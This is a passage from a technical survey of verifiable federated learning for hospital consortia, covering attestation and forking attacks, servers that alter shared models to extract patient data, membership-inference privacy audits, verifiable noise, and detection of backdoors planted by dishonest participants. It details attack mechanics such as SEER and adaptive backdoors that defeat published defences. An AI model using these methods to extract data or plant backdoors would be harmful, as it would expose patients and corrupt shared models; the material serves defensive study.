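The auditor checks the signatures and compares each code hash with a list of approved programs. It then links records wherever one's output matches another's input, and compares the resulting graph with the one the agreed procedure should produce.

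If the server leaves out B's update, the combining record lists two noisy updates instead of three. Every signature is still valid and every hash still has a match, so the auditor can detect the omission only from the shape of the graph. If A doesn't add noise, a line runs directly from training to combining. If B changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset hash in its next training record changes too. A missing line shows that someone altered a file in transit or withheld a record. For these checks, the auditor needs only hashes, not patient data.

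The design has two weaknesses that matter to a consortium. The server's operator can read any update that enters its exclave, so the hospitals still need secure aggregation or noise to protect their patients. Each record also proves only that the code produced this output at least once, not that it ran only once. A hospital could apparently run the noise step twenty times, submit the result with the least noise and withhold the other nineteen records without leaving a gap in the graph.

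### What the GPT-2 experiment measured

Guo and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text divided among four participants. Each participant had one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and added noise for differential privacy after every round. The ten rounds of training took about 3.3 hours.

| Component | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,659 s | 73% |
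| Adding noise | 1,176 s | 10% |
| Combining updates | 50 s | under 1% |
| Updating the model | 29 s | under 1% |
| Coordination and data transfer | 1,983 s | 17% |

VerifiableFL processed data less than 10% more slowly than the same software without protection. Running each participant's software in a single protected virtual machine, with attestation only at the start, slowed processing by less than 4%. Across all six models tested, VerifiableFL's overhead stayed below 12%. Signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds. Moving the model between virtual machines adds more time, and the model has to move because each task needs its own machine to get its own attestation.

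Rizzini and colleagues list 866 seconds per round for evidence of correct training. That figure is the 8,659 seconds of training time in the table divided by ten, and a participant would have spent most of that time anyway.

Auditing is also fast. In a test with artificial records, an ordinary virtual machine checked 1,000 rounds with ten participants in 2 seconds, and the records took up 17 megabytes. With 100 participants, the check took 19 seconds and the records took up 162 megabytes. The disk that checks its contents against a Merkle tree delivered data 62% more slowly than an ordinary one, which a hospital with large scans might notice.

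The survey also lists measurements on AMD and NVIDIA products, although it correctly states that no commodity hardware matches the exclave design. On current AMD chips, software in a protected virtual machine shares a secret key with the security processor. A true exclave would replace this key with a memory page that only the exclave and the security processor can access, which would require a change to AMD's firmware.

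Guo and colleagues could not change the firmware because it is proprietary, so they used unmodified chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud and had a *virtual TPM*, a software stand-in for a security chip, sign the records. True exclaves would probably run at a similar speed, since AMD's security processor delivers a signed report in under 7 milliseconds. But Guo and colleagues call the virtual TPM's security guarantees "slightly weaker", and its signing key appears to sit in software inside the virtual machine. Exclaves are supposed to avoid secrets of this kind.

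### Why a server might run the same round twice

An enclave that otherwise protects secret data can still leak it if the operator can restart the enclave. An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it crashes, so it has to save its state outside in encrypted form. The operator cannot read the saved copy but can start two enclaves from it, which is called a *forking attack*.

Suppose the enclave adds noise of 137 to the weighted total of 2,000 and releases 2,137. The operator starts a second enclave from the same saved state, leaves out hospital A and receives 1,937. The difference is 200, so A's update was 0.2. Drawing fresh noise each time would not help, because the operator could repeat the round many times and average the noise away.

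*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) presents a way for participants to prevent this. It considers a training method in which each round's noise depends on the noise of earlier rounds. This reduces the total noise, but running one round twice can then expose earlier updates as well. All participants first approve one starting enclave. Each round then runs as follows.

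1. The operator starts an enclave with the saved state, the list of participants and a history of earlier rounds, linked in a hash chain.
2. The enclave produces an attestation that covers these inputs and the latest hash in the history.
3. A group of participants, whom the previous round's enclave chose at random, audit this attestation. Each signs only if it has not already signed for the same point in the history.
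4. Once enough auditors have signed, the enclave draws the auditors for the next round and adds an entry to the history.
5. The participants check the new entry and send their encrypted updates. The enclave releases only the noisy total.

A second enclave started from the same copy would present the same point in the history, and honest auditors would refuse to sign that point again. The operator can succeed only if many auditors are dishonest, which is unlikely because the operator cannot choose them.

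Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors are needed for ten million devices and 10,000 rounds. If a tenth of the devices are dishonest and a tenth drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the chance that a fork ever succeeds to at most one in a hundred million. The same limit holds for the chance that missing auditors ever stop the process. An audit adds about 5 kilobytes of traffic, and only about one device in eight would have to perform one during training. The required number of auditors rises quickly if few devices are available, because the operator proposes the candidates and can include every dishonest device.

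A consortium of ten hospitals is too small to draw 129 auditors, but all ten can audit every round. If each enclave needs eight signatures, a fork between two rival enclaves requires sixteen. Honest hospitals sign only once, so at least six of the ten would have to be dishonest and sign twice. The round can still go ahead with two hospitals absent. If all ten must sign, one honest hospital can prevent a fork, but the round stops if any hospital is absent.

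The calculation for ten million devices also assumes a trusted registry that certifies the list of participants and guarantees that no more than the stated share are dishonest. That assumption is hard to justify for phones but much easier for a consortium of known hospitals. Both settings also require that the enclave leak no secret data, and Takagi and Hasegawa exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model.

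### Google's ledger and public log

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), a design from Google Research, prevents repeated runs with a permanent program called the *ledger*, which runs in its own enclave and holds the keys for decrypting device uploads. Each device encrypts its upload and attaches an *access policy*, a complete list of the computations that may ever use that upload. The ledger gives other attested programs access only for the steps the policy allows, and it tracks runs so that the operator cannot exceed the permitted number.

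Unlike secure aggregation alone, an enclave can protect hospital A even if B and C collude with the operator. Its access policy can require it to add noise before it releases anything, and that noise limits what the colluding parties learn about A.

In a section added in March 2025, Eichner and colleagues describe how outsiders can check the system. Rekor, a public append-only log, lists every ledger program and access policy that a device could accept. A researcher who owns none of the devices can therefore inspect the permitted programs and look for a policy that requires too little noise. The log makes a bad policy hard to hide, though the operator can still write one.

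The log covers what the operator may do with the data. It does not show which permitted computations actually ran, or whether the inputs were honest. A hospital also could not use it to discover that the operator never passed the hospital's update to the computation, because the design is meant to prove privacy, not fair treatment of contributions. Some software, such as the part that schedules computations, needs no attestation because it cannot break the policy.

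*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presents a prototype version for large models. Training inside enclaves would allow models too big to send to participants. But participants would have to upload encrypted data instead of updates, which would remove the main reason many hospitals choose federated learning.

### What a valid attestation still depends on

All this evidence depends on the chip maker, whose certificates distinguish a genuine processor from a program that imitates one. Anyone who obtained the maker's keys could certify a fake. Eichner and colleagues argue that participants' privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. A flaw in the chip does harm only if an operator exploits it. This is reassuring if the operator is a neutral company with a reputation to protect, but less so if it is a competitor.

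The argument does not help when a participant attests to its own training, because Hospital B is then both the party under suspicion and the owner of the machine. Guo and colleagues assume there are no advanced physical attacks on the hardware, and Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. Both companies responded that these products are not designed to withstand such attacks. B could give up physical access by renting protected machines from a cloud provider, as in the GPT-2 experiment, but its records would then have to leave the building, even if only in encrypted form.

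Rizzini and colleagues warn that changes to the hardware maker's certificates complicate audits years later. The hospitals can check each attestation during its round and store it with the certificates and the result. The transcript should also contain the attestation's hash, so that someone who later extracts a signing key cannot insert a backdated forgery.

The attested program may also be wrong. If the agreed code ignores record counts, the enclave will return 0.23 instead of 0.20 in every round, and the attestation will still be valid. A matching measurement shows only that the server ran the program the hospitals approved. Checking that the program is correct requires reviewing its code. Short programs are easier to review. Takagi and Hasegawa kept the part that manages the history to about 700 lines, not counting libraries.

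A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require participants to trust the chip maker, but it also proves only the specified statement.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to trust | The chip maker, its certificates and the physical security of the machine | Mathematical assumptions and, in some systems, whoever created the keys |
| What people must review | The program | The statement and the software that turns it into a proof |
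| What a late audit needs | The attestation and the certificates from that time | The proof and the public values for checking it |
| Main cost | Suitable processors and a small slowdown | Computing time |

The difference in computing time is large even for the combining step. In figures that Rizzini and colleagues collected, an enclave combined updates to an image network from 40 participants in 2.7 seconds. zkFL took about 15 minutes to prove the combination of 32 participants' updates to another image network, and 7.5 minutes to check the proof. The networks and machines differ, so the comparison is rough.

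A 15-minute wait is acceptable if a round lasts a day, so a consortium could use proofs for combining updates and trusted hardware for training, where proofs are still too slow. The consortium could also have hospitals mask their updates before sending them to the enclave, so that an operator who breaks into it sees only the masked values and their total. The enclave could then no longer inspect individual updates, so hospital B would again have to prove that its update is within the limit.

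## Checking that the model does not expose a participant's data

Masking and trusted hardware can hide hospital A's update, but the shared model can still expose A's patients. A dishonest server can alter the model it sends so that A's next update reveals A's records. An honestly trained model can also memorise records and expose them to every other participant. A can check the model for signs of alteration before training it. Tests on the trained model can detect memorisation, and noise added during training can limit it.

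### How an altered model draws out data

For each record in a batch, training calculates a gradient, the change to each parameter that would reduce the error on that record. The update comes from the average of these gradients, which mixes information from all the records. But the size of each gradient depends on the model that A received, so whoever sets that model's parameters can make one record's gradient dominate the average.

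Suppose A trains on four records, and we follow a single parameter.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Altered model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Countless combinations of four numbers average 0.25, so the server can't work out any one record's gradient when the model is unaltered. With the altered model, it can multiply 0.20 by four to get record 4's gradient. A real gradient has millions of values, which can be enough to rebuild an image.

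Reconstructing a participant's data is much harder for a server that does not alter the model. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern networks, even if the batch contains only one image. The paper excludes attackers with detailed prior knowledge of the data and leaves open whether the result holds for other kinds of data.

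That uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project ended without an extension.

If a server alters only A's copy, the hospitals can detect the change by comparing hashes. If everyone receives the same altered model, the hashes match, and A has to examine the model itself.

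### What a hospital can check before it trains

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that participants could detect all the earlier attacks of this kind. Some of these attacks add a layer to the network or leave obvious patterns in its parameters. Others make one record dominate, as in the table, and A can measure this on its own data before sending anything:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{\text{layers}} \frac{\text{size of the largest single gradient}}{\text{sum of the sizes of the other gradients}}$$

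The honest model in the table scores 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, while the altered one scores infinity. A high score doesn't prove malice, because an honest model that fits its data too closely can also score high. A should still withhold its update, since the record would be just as exposed.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose a broader check that A runs before normal training begins.

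1. A picks 128 of its records at random and takes five training steps on them.
2. After each step, A notes the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the parameters in the layers that attacks usually target. For some layers, it measures the outputs instead.
3. A compares each new value $x$ with the values from earlier steps by calculating $Z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.
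4. If any $Z$ exceeds a set threshold, A sits out the round and sends nothing.

The check took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card. For a ResNet-18 that had not been tampered with, the highest $Z$ stayed below 4,000 throughout training. One known attack raised it to almost 100 billion after a single step.

That attack was easy to detect because its D-SNR is infinite. Even so, one of the reported values for the altered model, about 2,160 for the spread of a layer's weights, lies within the honest range. Wang and Li give no rates for false alarms or missed attacks, so a consortium would have to measure these on its own model before choosing a threshold.

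### Can an attack be both effective and hidden?

Garov and colleagues also built an attack, SEER, to pass the checks they had used on earlier attacks. Its model parameters show no hand-made patterns, and only the operator has the decoder that recovers the data. In tests on batches of up to 512 small photographs, SEER recovered a good copy of one image from between 88% and 99% of batches. With secure aggregation across four or eight participants, it still succeeded in 41% to 53% of attempts. Differential privacy was not an effective defense either.

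Wang and Li argue that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and well hidden under realistic training, and they give two reasons why SEER would fail in practice.

SEER relies on *batch normalisation*, which rescales each record's values using the statistics of the whole batch. Many newer networks instead handle each record separately. Wang and Li calculate that without batch normalisation, an attacker could single out one record in about 37% of batches, compared with over 90% for SEER. The lower rate is less reassuring than they suggest, because it would still be a serious leak for a hospital that trains on dozens of batches.

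Their other reason is more convincing. Garov and colleagues assumed that participants send an update after a single training step. In federated averaging, participants usually take many steps first, and these overwrite the server's alterations.

The two papers agree about the earlier attacks, and Garov and colleagues call detection by participants the most promising defence. They disagree about SEER. Garov and colleagues saw no clear way to detect it, while Wang and Li consider it impractical. Wang and Li do not report testing their detector against it. SEER worked when training used batch normalisation and single-step updates. A consortium can avoid these conditions by using another form of normalisation and requiring several local steps per round.

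Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, did examine SEER, along with three other recent attacks. Their method compares the received model with the one A trained in the previous round, using A's own records. A SEER model classified these records much worse and produced much smaller gradients. In the standard setting, A rejects the model if at least two of the following are true:

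- the average gradient size has fallen by more than 50%
- the spread of gradient sizes has fallen by more than 20%
- the average gradient size is less than a tenth of what it was

Carletti and colleagues report that participants can detect these attacks effectively with such checks. A participant who looks only at the new model can therefore miss SEER, but can apparently detect it by comparing that model with an older one. The comparison requires an earlier model that has not been tampered with, and a hospital that has missed several rounds may mistake normal progress for an attack. Garov and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily adapt to ad hoc checks.

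### Testing for memorised records

A model can memorise training records even if everyone follows the rules. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, and a *membership inference* test uses this difference. Hospital A measures the model's error on some records that it used in training and on similar ones that it held back, then labels a record "used" if the error is below a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of used records that A labels "used", and the false-positive rate is the share of held-back records that it labels "used".

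Differential privacy limits how well any such test can work, because its limit also applies to the probability that A guesses "used":

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

Suppose the consortium promised an $\varepsilon$ of 2, and A's test has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If we ignore the tiny $\delta$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 would limit the true-positive rate to 7.4% at that false-positive rate. If A tested enough records, the result shows that the model does not meet the promised $\varepsilon$.

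| Records in each group | True positives | False positives | $\varepsilon$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 3.24 |
| No sampling error | 50% | 1% | 3.91 |

The first two rows use the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval for each rate, with the guesses treated as independent. A just fails to refute the claimed 2 with 100 records per group but easily refutes it with 1,000.

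### Planting records for a fairer test

A's used and unused records may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the unused scans came from a newer machine, the test could distinguish the groups even if the model had memorised nothing. A can avoid this by inventing unusual records, known as *canaries*, and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in training. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with introducing planted records to measure memorisation.

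The standard audit repeats the training many times, sometimes with one planted record and sometimes without it. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs at well over 100, which is unrealistic for a consortium whose training takes weeks.

An auditor can use less compute by planting many records in a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) explains that the auditor then guesses which of them were used in training and may skip uncertain ones. The auditor calculates a lower limit for $\varepsilon$ from the number of guesses and the number that were correct. However, planted records can interfere with one another and become harder to detect. Dagréou and colleagues propose a way to design the records that reduces this interference.

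These tests need many planted records. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) used 3,000, plus 3,000 held back for comparison. A hospital with 1,000 real patients could not add that many without distorting its data, so the consortium should agree on a number. A should also commit to the invented records and the coin tosses before training. Otherwise it could change them afterwards to make the test result look better or worse.

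### An audit of a federated model

*Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) uses membership inference to measure how much a dishonest server can increase memorisation. The server sends most participants a model that combines everyone's updates, but sends its target a model based only on the target's own update. Over several rounds, the target's model fits the target's data more and more closely.

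They ran the test on the target's model after honest combination and again after dishonest combination. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen used record above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Dataset | Honest server | Dishonest server |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.511 | 0.701 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.504 | 0.655 |
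| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 0.751 | 0.969 |

The tissue images are the closest to a hospital's data. Even with an honest server, the test ranked three out of four pairs correctly on these images, which is worrying.

El Mestari and colleagues also tested ways for the target to detect the attack on its own. In one, each participant adds a faint secret pattern to its update. Honest averaging dilutes the pattern, so a strong trace in the returned model suggests that the server favoured that participant. In an experiment with five participants and one target, this method detected the attack in the first round on all five datasets, with 75% to 100% accuracy. When the server targeted three of seven participants together, the method failed on four of the five datasets.

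Participants can also mislabel a few of their own records and check whether the returned model reproduces the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, about half of this method's alarms were false. Both methods are meant for participants that cannot communicate with one another. Hospitals that can compare hashes of the models they receive have a more reliable test, because this attack requires the server to send different models to different participants.

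### Why a passed test is no guarantee

A membership test can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but a better test might find more. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes CANIFE, a method that plants specially designed records in federated training. The privacy loss it measured per round was well below the theoretical limit. The limit may be higher than the actual loss, or the planted records may not have revealed all of the leak.

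The size of the test also limits what it can find. With 100 records in each group, even a perfect score would only show that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.3, so the test could not reveal a true value of 8.

An average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose a model exposes one patient in a thousand with certainty and reveals nothing about the others. The AUC would be 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A patient with a rare disease is more likely to be the one exposed, so A should check its most unusual records separately.

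The other hospitals may also have more information than A used in its test. If B has kept the shared model from every round, it can study how the model changed, while A may have tested only the final version.

### Verifying that someone added the promised noise

Differential privacy also protects against attacks that nobody has thought to test, but only if someone actually adds the noise. A hospital that adds its own noise controls its own protection. The model usually stays more accurate if the server instead adds noise once to the total, but then the hospitals have to trust the server. The server still sees the exact total, so its noise protects patients only from people who see the released model.

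In the running example, the weighted total is 2,000. If the server releases 2,137, nobody can tell whether it drew the noise of 137 at random or picked it. It could pick noise close to zero to make the model more accurate, or pick noise that steers the model. *VDDP* (2025) points out that an ordinary proof of correct computation is not enough, because a randomised procedure has many valid results. The server has to prove that it did not choose among them.

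**Committed random seeds** prevent the server from picking the noise. As with the masks in secure aggregation, a public procedure expands a short seed into all the noise for a round. If the server chose the seed alone, it could test thousands and keep the one that produces the least noise. Instead, the server and the hospitals each commit to a random number. The hospitals then reveal theirs, and the server adds them to its own secret number to get the seed.

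Suppose the server committed to 61 and the hospitals' numbers add up to 58. The total is 119, and because the arithmetic wraps around at 100, the seed is 19. The server could not control the seed because it had fixed 61 before it saw the other numbers. The hospitals do not know 61, so they cannot calculate the noise and subtract it. One honest hospital is enough to make the seed unpredictable. Real seeds are much longer, because anyone could try all 100 possible seeds in this example.

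The same method would stop a hospital in VerifiableFL from rerunning the noise step until it gets a result it likes, because every run would produce the same noise.

**Verifiable random functions** avoid the need to agree on a new seed every round. The server has a secret key, and for each input the function gives exactly one random-looking output, with a proof that anyone can check using the server's public key. If the specification fixes the input for round 12, the server cannot redraw the noise for that round. The server must register its key before the hospitals add a random value of their own to the inputs, or it could try many keys. But checking the proof normally requires seeing the output, and anyone who sees the output can remove the noise. The server can show it to a trusted auditor or prove in zero knowledge that it used the correct output.

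**A proof of the noise step** is still necessary because a server could start from a perfectly random seed and then shrink the noise. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), users need assurance about the distribution of the noise, the most that one person's data can change the result, and the privacy budget. The budget is the total $\varepsilon$ the consortium allows.

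*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) builds the noise from coin tosses, which are easy to prove correct. The server commits to a list of secret bits. Public coin tosses that the server cannot control then determine which bits are flipped.

| Secret bit | Public coin | Final bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (keep) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (flip) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 (keep) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 (keep) | 1 |

The final bits add up to 3. Counted in hundreds, the updates total 20, so the server announces 23. Everyone subtracts 2, the average sum of four coin tosses, and gets 21, or 2,100 instead of the true 2,000. The server cannot bias the final bits because the public coins came later, and the hospitals cannot work them out because the secret bits stay hidden.

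To check the result, a hospital multiplies the commitments to the updates by the commitments to the final bits. The product must match a commitment to 23, as in the earlier check of the plain sum. The hospital can itself adjust the commitment for each flipped bit without learning the bit. Real systems need far more than four tosses.

Other designs support different kinds of noise. VDDP expands a seed and proves the calculation in zero knowledge. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the party adding the noise and the party checking it jointly generate a commitment to the noise.

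Privacy loss builds up over rounds, so patients can have less protection than they expect even when every round has a valid proof. Under the simplest rule, the $\varepsilon$ values are summed, so fifty rounds at 0.1 each give a total of 5. More precise methods often give a lower total. The transcript should therefore record the noise level and $\varepsilon$ of every round, including rounds the consortium later discards, since participants have already seen those models.

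## Testing the shared model for backdoors and unsafe behaviour

A model can keep every patient's record private and still give dangerous answers. Hospital A has its own copy of the shared model, so it can test the model on its own patients without asking anyone. These tests find many ordinary faults but can easily miss a backdoor. Hospitals can find more problems by combining their results.

### What a hospital can test alone

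A sets aside some records, say 1,000 scans, that it never uses for training, and runs each new shared model on them. It should decide in advance which results it will accept. This test catches crude poisoning. According to *CARVY-FL* (2026), attacks meant to make a model worse in general are relatively easy to detect because they lower accuracy on clean data, while backdoors are a more serious threat.

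Overall accuracy can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 50 of A's 1,000 scans are of children. The previous model made 40 errors, 2 of them on children, and the new one makes 48 errors, 12 of them on children. The overall error rate has risen from 4.0% to 4.8%, which could be chance, but the rate for children has risen from 4% to 24%. A should compare the two models separately for each age group, sex and type of scanner, and a bank could do the same for each type of customer.

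Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a model makes no errors in $n$ tests, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 1,000 scans, $p$ is about 0.3%, and for the 50 scans of children alone, it is 5.8%. Both limits apply only to inputs like those A tested. If a small mark in the corner triggers a backdoor and none of A's scans has that mark, the model could be wrong on every marked scan and still pass all 1,000 tests.

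Testing every round also produces false alarms. If A's check wrongly fails 5% of good models, A has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in fifty rounds. A can keep a second set of records to confirm a failure before acting on it.

If the failure is real, A needs the right to refuse the new model and keep using an older one. But A cannot train from the older model while the others train from the new one, because all participants have to start a round from the same parameters. Either A sits out or the whole consortium goes back to an older model. Going back one round will not remove a backdoor that entered ten rounds ago, so the hospitals should keep older models and test those too.

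### Voting on a new model

Hospital B may have types of patients that Hospital A lacks, so it may notice errors in the shared model that A cannot detect from its own records. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed that participants vote on each new model.

1. The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen participants.
2. Each participant runs all these models on its own records. For every category, it measures how often a model misses records that belong there and how often it wrongly puts other records there.
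3. It calculates how these error rates changed from each accepted model to the next, and from the last accepted model to the new one.
4. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusually far from the earlier ones.
5. If at least $q$ participants vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the last accepted one.

The comparison by category can reveal a change that overall accuracy hides.

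| Errors on 1,000 scans | Last accepted model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours labelled healthy | 4 | 15 | +11 |
| Healthy scans labelled as tumours | 36 | 25 | −11 |
| All errors | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If earlier changes were never larger than 2 in either direction, a change of 11 stands out. The scans don't need to contain the trigger, because planting a backdoor often changes the model's answers on ordinary records too. An attacker can try to avoid these side effects, but can check for them only on records it has. The method also works with secure aggregation, since participants examine only the combined model.

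Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with an attack that made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With 20 earlier changes for comparison and $q = 5$, the participants detected every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server testing alone on its own small dataset also detected every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. When the attacker knew the method and tried to evade it, participants missed no attacks in two settings and 11% in a third.

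Each main result comes from five runs with at most three attacks per run, or at most 15 attacks in total. By the formula above, even detecting all 15 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%.

The results also depend heavily on how many earlier changes the participants compare. With 10 instead of 20, they missed every attack on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. With 30, they missed 20% to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. A consortium would have to simulate attacks on its own model to choose a suitable number. It would also have to work out when voting can begin, because early models change too much between rounds. Andreina and colleagues began voting either after about 500 rounds or on a model that had already trained for 10,000.

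### When voters lie or have unusual patients

When hospitals vote on whether to accept the shared model, a dishonest hospital can vote to accept a model it has poisoned or to reject a good one. An honest hospital can also vote wrongly if its patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

| The eight honest hospitals | Votes to reject a poisoned model | Votes to reject a clean model | Values of $q$ that work |
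|---|---|---|---|
| All judge correctly | 8 | 2 | 3 to 8 |
| Three miss the attack | 5 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Three miss the attack and also reject clean models | 5 | 5 | None |

When Andreina and colleagues ran tests against the attacker who knew the method, up to half of the voters misjudged a poisoned model. They estimate that ten voters could tolerate three liars at that error rate. This estimate is optimistic because it accounts for honest voters who miss attacks but not for those who reject clean models.

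A rejection discards everyone's work for that round and does not show who caused the problem. A hospital could therefore poison every round to stop training without being identified.

### Examining each hospital's model in protected hardware

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, retested BaFFLe with an attack that keeps the poisoned model's behaviour close to normal. BaFFLe failed to stop it, and the backdoor worked on 80% of triggered inputs. Rieger and colleagues argue that a careful attacker will always make the model's final answers on ordinary records look normal. Their system, CrowdGuard, instead examines the calculations inside each participant's model before the server combines the models.

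Sending A's model to the other hospitals would normally expose information about A's patients. CrowdGuard therefore sends models only between attested enclaves, and hospital B's enclave examines A's model without showing it to B.

1. B's enclave runs B's records through the last shared model and every hospital's new model, and stores the output of each layer.
2. For each layer, it measures how far every new model's outputs have moved from those of the shared model. It compares these distances with those of B's own new model, which B knows to be honest.
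3. It reduces the comparisons to one number per model and uses statistical tests to check whether the numbers above and below the median are spread in the same way.
4. If they are not, it divides the models into two groups, marks the smaller one as suspicious and repeats the tests on the rest.
5. It sends the server a list with one vote per model.

The server divides the lists into two groups, discards the smaller one, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Suppose four of ten hospitals are attackers who approve one another's models and accuse everyone else. Their lists look very different from those of the six honest hospitals, so the server discards them. If one honest hospital has made a mistake, the server still adopts the list that the other five share.

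The attackers could instead copy the honest votes on every model except a poisoned one. The second step is meant to prevent this, but it works only if enough honest lists are identical. If unusual patients lead the honest hospitals to make different mistakes, the attackers' four identical lists could outnumber any matching set of honest ones.

The enclaves keep the models secret, but an attacker can still corrupt its own enclave's vote by giving it manipulated records. CrowdGuard therefore needs an honest majority.

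In tests on two image collections, CrowdGuard found every poisoned model and excluded no clean ones, even with 49 attackers among 100 participants. It also worked when ten participants each had images from a different category. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside an enclave and 18.1 seconds outside it.

The only reported failure was in the first round, when training started from random parameters. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the figures in the results table mean that it rejected every one. Rieger and colleagues say that the backdoor did not take hold at this stage and that detection was perfect from the next round.

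### Later attacks and defences

Perfect scores like these depend on which attacks the researchers tried. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven other defences against an attacker that sees every honest update before submitting its own and knows exactly how the defence works. Four or fewer attackers among 20 participants were enough to defeat each of the seven. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for six of the defences.

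| Defence | Attackers needed | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of each update | 1 | 90% |
| Krum, which selects the most typical update | 1 | 97% |
| Further training on clean data | 1 | 87% |
| Median of means, which averages updates in groups and takes the median | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME, which combines filtering, a length limit and noise | 2 | 56% |
| Multi-Metrics, which selects updates by three measures of distance | 4 | 99% |

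BaFFLe and CrowdGuard were not among the seven. The attacker also knows more than a dishonest hospital usually would, since secure aggregation hides the other hospitals' updates. But a hospital could see those updates if it colluded with the operator of a server that doesn't use secure aggregation.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by how far a poisoned update lies from the honest ones. Filters and length limits stop distant updates but let small changes through. Further training on clean data removes weak backdoors but not strongly embedded ones. Combining the two approaches can stop attacks that either would miss alone, and three such combinations withstood every attack in the experiments.

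The combinations require the server to have some clean data (2,000 images in the main setup). A trusted hospital could do this step on its own records, but the other hospitals would then depend on its honesty. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers it unrealistic to assume that the server has clean data, because federated learning is supposed to keep data away from the server.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code behind earlier experiments. One attack became much weaker after they corrected the range of its input values. The code for another attack implemented a defence incorrectly, which made that defence look less effective than it was. Experiments also differ in how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much participants' data varies, so detection rates from different papers are hard to compare.

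False alarms remain a problem in newer systems. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and Wu, 2026) reports that when participants' data differed, the closest competing method of similar effectiveness wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest participants. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged fewer than 10% and kept the backdoor's success rate below 2.1%. It replaces a suspicious update with a scaled-down copy of a similar honest one, so if it wrongly flags a children's hospital, the model misses what it could have learned from that hospital's patients.

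In SafeFL, a system that Dou, Wang and colleagues present in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server creates artificial test data from the history of shared models. One version flags every participant whose model's error on this data is at or above the median, so it would flag at least five of ten hospitals in every round even if all ten were honest. A second version looks for groups of similar errors instead.

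### Searching for the trigger together

Participants can also try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system for networks without a central server, where participants send models directly to one another.

When hospital A receives hospital B's model, A looks for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many of A's records. A may find such a patch even if B is honest. For example, if most of B's patients have pneumonia, B's model may lean towards that diagnosis, and A could mistake this for a backdoor.

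A therefore asks the other hospitals that received B's model which patches they reconstructed. If B planted a mark in the bottom-right corner, those patches will tend to cluster there. If B is honest, each hospital's patch depends on its own records, so the patches look scattered and unrelated. A rejects the model only if a minimum number of other hospitals found a patch similar to its own.

This minimum also protects against hospitals that lie. Suppose three of ten hospitals are attackers and A needs four confirmations. The attackers are too few to frame an honest hospital by themselves. If B is an attacker, the other two can deny finding anything, but six honest hospitals besides A can still confirm the patch. The network eventually excludes hospitals whose models fail repeatedly.

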